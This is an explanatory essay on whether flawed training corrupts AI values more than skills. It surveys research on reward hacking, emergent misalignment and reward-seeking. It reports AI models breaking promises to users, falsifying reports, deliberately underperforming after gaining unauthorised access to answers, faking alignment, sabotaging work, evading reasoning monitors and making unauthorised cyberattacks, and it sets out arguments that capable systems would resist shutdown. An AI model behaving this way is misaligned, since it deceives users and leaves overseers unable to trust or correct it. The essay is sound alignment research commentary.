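| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned from any documents. In a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was also small early in training and large later. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leaders wanted honesty, then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user.

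Suppose a developer sees a model break 87 per cent of its promises and trains it until it breaks only 9 per cent. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned only that the checker now rewards honesty. Any test that the model recognises as graded would give the same result in both cases. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its underlying preferences.

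A fall in visible misbehaviour is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of better conduct. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor in a simulation of OpenAI's internal work, but it was also much better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors rely on.

Models can distort tests of skill in the same way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who relied on that score would misjudge what the model could do, and customers would have no reason to complain because the model was better than its score.

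The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. The documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The team had to adjust its method extensively before it worked reliably, so a small gap in another model could mean either little reward-seeking or unsuitable documents.

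### Can a coding fault turn into bad conduct?

Faults in capability rewards and value rewards may not be separate. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, through invented documents or hints in its instructions, and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the tricks worked. They reported that the model learned to cheat, and that in separate tests it also pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful plans and attempted sabotage.

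After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, taking actions with software tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem solved. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped, perhaps because it gave the model less reason to associate cheating with being a bad character.

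The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with four open models. When the instructions described three ways to cheat and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat. When the models knew of the tricks only from invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Misconduct beyond cheating was less consistent. After training with the documents, the smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases in one run and 10.0 per cent in another, averaged over several tests. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 per cent in the first run. The same model also behaved slightly worse after training on tasks without loopholes, so it is harder to tell how much of the effect came from cheating.

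The institute also added different sentences to the instructions of a larger Olmo model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well. The samples were small, but a reward-seeking model would behave this way.

Other researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b by reinforcement learning on varied programming tasks with loopholes, without giving them documents or hints about cheating. Both models found the loopholes, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both also cheated more in some unfamiliar environments. But they showed almost no misconduct in the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. No wider misconduct appeared even when the researchers told the models in the strongest terms that cheating was wrong and then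 rewarded them in training for cheating anyway.

The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks without changing in character. They also note that almost all the tasks involved software and that the training may have been too weak. The starting model may matter too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on one set of exploits used new exploits more often only when asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

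Tests of misconduct could still miss a subtler change. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They compared how often each model followed the checker's preference between two ways of building a list in code. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Both ways of building a list are harmless, so a test for bad behaviour would not detect the change. The change would matter once the checker rewarded something the developers did not want, and until then they could easily mistake it for obedience.

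## Is the difference between beliefs and values one of kind or of degree?

People who accept that every checker makes mistakes still disagree about how beliefs and values differ. Some think the difference is one of kind, so a capable system will tend to correct its false beliefs but keep its bad aims, however good measurement becomes. Others think the difference is one of degree, because good conduct is only harder to measure than good programming, and that it will shrink as developers get better at measuring conduct.

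### Why true beliefs serve almost any aim

Suppose a farmer controls a gate between a field and a river. In heavy rain the field fills with water, and opening the gate drains it. In dry weather the river stands higher than the field, so an open gate lets water in. The chance of heavy rain tomorrow is 80 per cent, but the farmer thinks it is 20 per cent and keeps the gate shut. The field then stays dry only if the rain doesn't come, a 20 per cent chance. With the right forecast, the farmer would open the gate, and the field would have an 80 per cent chance of staying dry.

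A saboteur who wants the field flooded and believes the same false forecast opens the gate, and also has a 20 per cent chance of success. The right forecast raises that to 80 per cent too, so the same correction helps two agents with opposite aims.

The farmer would refuse a pill that creates a desire for flooded fields. A farmer who took it and had the right forecast would shut the gate, leaving the field only a 20 per cent chance of staying dry. Judged by the farmer's present wishes, the pill does as much harm as the false forecast did. For the same reason, the saboteur would refuse a pill that creates a liking for dry fields.

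An agent of this sort chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s | a) U(s),

where P(s | a) is the probability it gives to outcome s after that action, and U(s) is how much it wants that outcome. A more accurate P generally helps, whatever U is. No observation can show the agent that its U is wrong, because U makes no claim about what will happen.

Both sides have exceptions. Somebody who mainly wants to stay hopeful may avoid a medical test, and Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would blind itself rather than learn. Some agents also want their aims to change, such as a smoker who wants to lose the craving. But the smoker is judging the craving by another desire, and somebody with different desires would keep the craving.

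Soares argues that training pushes a system's abilities toward a particular form but leaves its aim a free parameter. He points out that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires. He also expects growing ability to work against some trained habits. For example, a system that has learned to accept shutdown will reach most of its aims more easily if it stays switched on, and it is more likely to notice this as its reasoning improves.

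The argument came up again after GPT-4 appeared. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they had thought, since the model seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. In the discussion that followed, a defender of their position replied that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences.

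To support this, the defender imagined developers who want a system to have many skills, such as playing Atari games, and to want as much diamond in the universe as possible. The system might instead want to calculate digits of pi, and make diamond only because it has worked out that its programmers are looking for that. It would behave like a system that really wanted diamond, so training wouldn't select against it. Getting better at one game would tend to make it better at others, but wouldn't make it care more about diamond. A reasoning fault that damaged its astrophysics would probably damage its economics too, whereas indifference to human welfare need not damage either. And if training got it only as far as liking carbon atoms, nothing would push it to go on to want diamond.

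### Can a system repair its own mistakes?

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, extends this reasoning to faulty training in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026). He agrees that training environments are never quite what their designers think, and argues that this mismatch harms values much more than abilities.

This is partly because a faulty environment still teaches some ability. If engineers meant to train a model on weather data but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would forecast poorly but would still have learned a good deal. Even fooling a checker can take ingenuity. A faulty reward for kindness, however, teaches whatever behavior it happens to reward. Bushnaq adds that a well-meaning model might not score highest even when training goes roughly to plan, because it would pass up chances to please the raters.

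The rest of his argument is about what happens after training. Suppose training leaves a model with a habit of starting the answer to any logarithm problem with the digit 2. The model later uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation gives absurd results. A competent model would find the error and recalculate without help from its trainers.

Suppose instead that training meant to teach kindness has also left the model with a wish to make people depend on it. If the model notices the wish, it may decide to suppress it, keep it, or drop the kindness. Its other desires will determine the choice, because no physical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, will show that the wish was a mistake. Bushnaq compares this to how people treat traits they inherited from evolution. They try to calm the adrenaline that spoils a maths test, but they feel no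 need to correct their interest in sex, even though contraception has separated it from reproduction.

The experiments with faulty checkers show that this repair can fail. Wu and Tang's models got worse at programming when they learned to overwrite their tests, and the model trained with the "python" fault lost nearly all its ability to do arithmetic. Bushnaq allows for such cases by requiring that the flaw be small enough for the model to detect what is going wrong. The repair may also not last, because a language model that finds its logarithm mistake during one job has not changed its internal numbers. It will start the next job with the same habit unless it keeps notes or a developer trains on the episode.

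### Training scores conduct as well

Critics of the asymmetry reply that in training, the world affects a model only through the score, and developers can score anything. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post imagined a training set in which half of the examples reward doing the right thing. A model with the wrong preferences would score as badly as one with false beliefs, so training should correct both.

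The same critic argued that a model that has learned part of an aim is still pushed towards the rest, because feedback becomes finer as a learner improves. A simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk well. Similarly, a model that has learned never to lie will next lose reward in the rare cases where lying is right, such as when hiding somebody from murderers.

Quintin Pope, another critic, argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution's failure to make people want what it selected for is weak evidence about AI training. Natural selection could shape a person's desires only indirectly, through genes that guide how a brain learns, while developers adjust the whole AI system directly.

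Yudkowsky often points out that people love ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved. Pope replies that people seek out ice cream only after they have eaten it and found it rewarding, and he concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, particularly when the reward comes from a learned model whose details nobody knows. One critic asked whether he was simply proposing to use the true reward function. Pope's admission is a large one because much of the trouble with checkers comes from not having that function.

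Pope also separates what a system does from what it wants. Yudkowsky worries that a system trained to predict people's preferences will try to make them easier to predict. Pope answers that such a system predicts without aiming to predict well, just as people see without arranging their lives around seeing well. If he is right, a language model trained on text will not turn into Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker. It is less clear whether this holds after reinforcement learning, since Højmark and colleagues found that a model's behaviour depended more on what it thought the checker rewarded as training went on.

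The critics have two further arguments, and both make values look more like beliefs.

What people want is a fact about the world, and models learn it by prediction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that as late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. The most impressive systems then learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played millions of games of Go against itself, and those games contained no information about kindness. Pretraining on human writing changed that. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher who left the field because he thinks current methods will be enough, told Transformer that the resulting models understand human values "fairly innately now".

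Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, went further in 2024, arguing that alignment will probably generalise further than capabilities. He reasoned that models get plenty of data about human values because people discuss them constantly, and that judging whether a situation is good is easier than bringing a good one about. He took the struggles of AI agents at the time as evidence that it is hard to act effectively over long periods. Agents have improved a great deal since, which weakens that evidence but not his point about data.

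People's reactions are also part of the world that a system has to deal with, so bad aims do bring penalties. A shopkeeper who cheats loses customers, and users' complaints helped push OpenAI to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. People also try to change or switch off a system whose aims threaten them. But a cheat mainly learns from angry customers which tricks they notice, which improves the cheat's beliefs but not necessarily the cheat's aims. Penalties change a system's aims only if somebody retrains it, and they work less well on a system that people can no longer switch off.

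### Knowing is not wanting

The standard reply to Garriga-Alonso and Millidge is that a system can know exactly what people want without wanting it too. A good fraudster, for example, understands the victim's hopes without wanting to fulfil them. Barnett opens his post by stressing that he doesn't accuse MIRI of having thought AIs would fail to understand human values. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky's side said it had always been talking about getting values into a system's preferences, a different problem from getting them into its predictions. On this account, the complexity of human wishes still matters because every detail has to be transferred into the system's preferences, and the transfer is unreliable.

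Soares said in 2022 that models' good answers to moral questions would be hardly any evidence about whether the models were aligned. As an analogy, he said that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't mean that a cleverer chimpanzee would be more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up hunger once it understood why hunger evolved.

Højmark and colleagues directly observed the gap between what a system knows and what it does when a late checkpoint of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty and then broke its promise. A system's output can also differ from its knowledge of plain facts. In the imaginary vault, the predictor may have the information that the diamond is gone while the reporter describes what a human viewer would believe. So the gap isn't limited to values, though one could say that whether a system reports its knowledge is a question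 about its conduct.

Someone who holds the degree view can accept all this and still think that the knowledge makes good values much easier to teach. If a model already has a concept of decent behaviour, training only has to connect its actions to that concept, and a few examples might be enough. Some experiments suggest that this happens, although in the best known of them, training made the model behave worse.

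In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with hidden security holes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a follow-up, a model trained to give birds their nineteenth-century names took on nineteenth-century opinions about women.

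OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar effect in a model trained on bad advice about one narrow topic. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns. The training strengthened patterns associated with malicious characters and weakened others associated with a helpful assistant, and changing these patterns changed the model's behaviour. The model seems to have learned which sort of character it was supposed to be and taken on that character's other traits.

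This result is a problem for the claim that a defect in caring need not show elsewhere, since here it spread widely. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky was among those who thought the result might be very good news, because a little training in good conduct might spread as widely. But good character would then also be easy to lose, and the spread may reflect patterns in human writing more than the nature of values. In the text a model is trained on, people who sabotage their customers tend to be unpleasant in other ways, so a good predictor of text would predict that the traits go together.

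Anthropic's researchers later found misconduct that did not spread. Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst-designed automatically graded tasks they could find. It cheated inventively on graded work, but Astral Codex Ten reports that it was no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

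*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the researchers' own post, adds that the starting model never made unauthorised cyberattacks, so the training is a likely cause of the later model's attacks.

Reinforcement learning on graded tasks is supposed to teach skills that carry over to ordinary use. In Hacker Opus, the cheating carried over much less. This fits the pattern Soares describes, in which abilities carry over further than aims, except that here the aims that carried over less were bad ones. If aims in general carry over poorly, developers can worry less about cheating learned from tests, but they can also rely less on kindness learned from chat.

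### Do today's models count as evidence?

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to identify where the optimists and pessimists disagree. In his reading, the optimists say that a system robustly motivated to be helpful can act on that motivation in a very wide range of situations. The pessimists ask whether the motivation is robust, and in particular whether it would survive the system repeatedly rebuilding its own ideas.

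Byrnes describes a process in which a learner generates ideas, discards those that don't hold up, and keeps building on the rest without limit. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way, with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago and no outside intelligence supplying new data. The models of early 2025, by contrast, improved because engineers gave them more computing power and new training. Within a conversation, a model can notice that an idea is wrong, but it can't remove the idea from its permanent knowledge the way a scientific community can by rewriting its textbooks.

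On this account, current models can't settle the dispute, because the change that worries the pessimists hasn't happened yet. In the discussion of his review, one reader replied that if each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, techniques that work on one should mostly work on the next, and developers will notice problems in advance. Garriga-Alonso and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, both give versions of this answer for Transformers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

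Byrnes's process also depends on a checker, which is the learner's own judgement. An idea survives if that judgement passes it, so a learner with a blind spot would keep building on mistakes it can't see. In engineering, a failure such as a collapsed bridge would eventually expose them. Exposing them might take much longer in philosophy or long-term planning, and a learner's beliefs on those subjects could drift much as the pessimists expect its aims to.

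### Records and scores

A third view is that the important line runs through beliefs and values alike, and separates learning from a fixed record from learning from a score that the learner can influence. Crossing this distinction with the older one gives four cells:

| | Fixed record | Score that the learner can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Predicting text | Training on tests |
| Values | Imitating examples of good conduct | Training on raters |

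Predicting text goes wrong in a limited way, because the model copies the errors in its record without making them more common.

Training on tests goes badly wrong mainly when one trick works on every task, but weak checks may also have a less obvious effect. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models aim to appear successful, and that they seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. This is one experienced user's impression, and he suspects that the lack of effort has partly separate causes.

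Training on raters can fail in the same way, because a model can learn to flatter them. The two right-hand cells are therefore more like each other than either is like its left-hand neighbour. This is the best evidence for drawing the line between records and scores.

Imitation can also be dangerous, even though a model trained on a fixed set of examples has no score to influence. It can learn bad conduct that goes well beyond what the examples contain. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* points out that the insecure-code result came from imitation, with no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a finding by Tice and colleagues (2026) that training on invented documents about misbehaving AIs increased misbehaviour, while documents about well-behaved AIs might reduce it. Developers can't always find the cause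 by reading the examples. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with Evans, describes training data that would have passed even a very thorough safety audit and still had dangerous effects.

So a model can't earn reward by gaming a fixed record, but training on a small part of the record can change the model's behavior well outside that part's subject. The rows of the table are also less separate than they look. Bird names are facts and secure programming is a skill, but training on either one changed the models' values.

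John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the right-hand column instead. As Astral Codex Ten understands him, some scores come from automatic graders, which a model can hack outright, and others come from graders applying loose criteria, which it can only flatter or subtly manipulate. Models correctly put people in the second group, so their misconduct towards people is subtler. This division also doesn't match the one between beliefs and values, because a model applying loose criteria may be grading a physics essay.

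The third view also does not refute Bushnaq's main argument. It concerns the records and scores developers use to train a model, while his argument is about a model that already has aims and acts on them. Training could corrupt skills and values in the same way, and a capable model could still later repair only its skills.

### What would tell the views apart?

All three views can explain most of what researchers have already seen, so it is more useful to look for experiments where they predict different results.

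In one such experiment, developers could give a purchasing agent two faults of similar strength: a false belief that one supplier always delivers late, and an unwanted preference for another supplier even when it costs the client more. The agent would then handle thousands of orders, updating its own memory as it goes. The first supplier's deliveries would arrive on time, contradicting the belief. Clients would complain about the overpriced orders they see, but they would never see some orders, and the agent could tell which ones.

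Developers could plant the same fault in two checkers, one for arithmetic and one for politeness, so that each accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. Once the fault has affected the model's behavior, they would remove it and train the model on unrelated tasks.

| View | The agent's orders that clients never see | The planted phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in kind | The false belief has gone, but the preference remains | Unrelated training repairs the arithmetic and leaves the manners as they were |
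| Difference of degree | Both faults have faded, if the complaints were as frequent and clear as the deliveries | Recovery depends on how much accurate feedback each gets, whatever the subject |
| Records and scores | Either fault may persist if the agent learned from ratings it could influence, and neither grows if it learned from a fixed log | The phrase spreads equally fast in both, and doesn't spread if the model learns from a fixed record |

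In the first experiment, only the hidden orders can separate the views, because an agent that had lost its preference and one that had learned to conceal it would make the same choices on the visible orders. A fair comparison would also be hard, because nobody has a common scale for the strength of a belief and a preference. Egashira and colleagues have in effect run the arithmetic half of the second experiment up to the point where the phrase takes hold, but without the politeness half, their work can't show whether the two subjects differ.

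Even clean results from current models might not settle much for the most committed pessimists. Soares writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability without the sudden break he predicts. He concedes that his view is inconvenient in that most of the early evidence he expected was already in by 2022, so people who were sceptical then are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.
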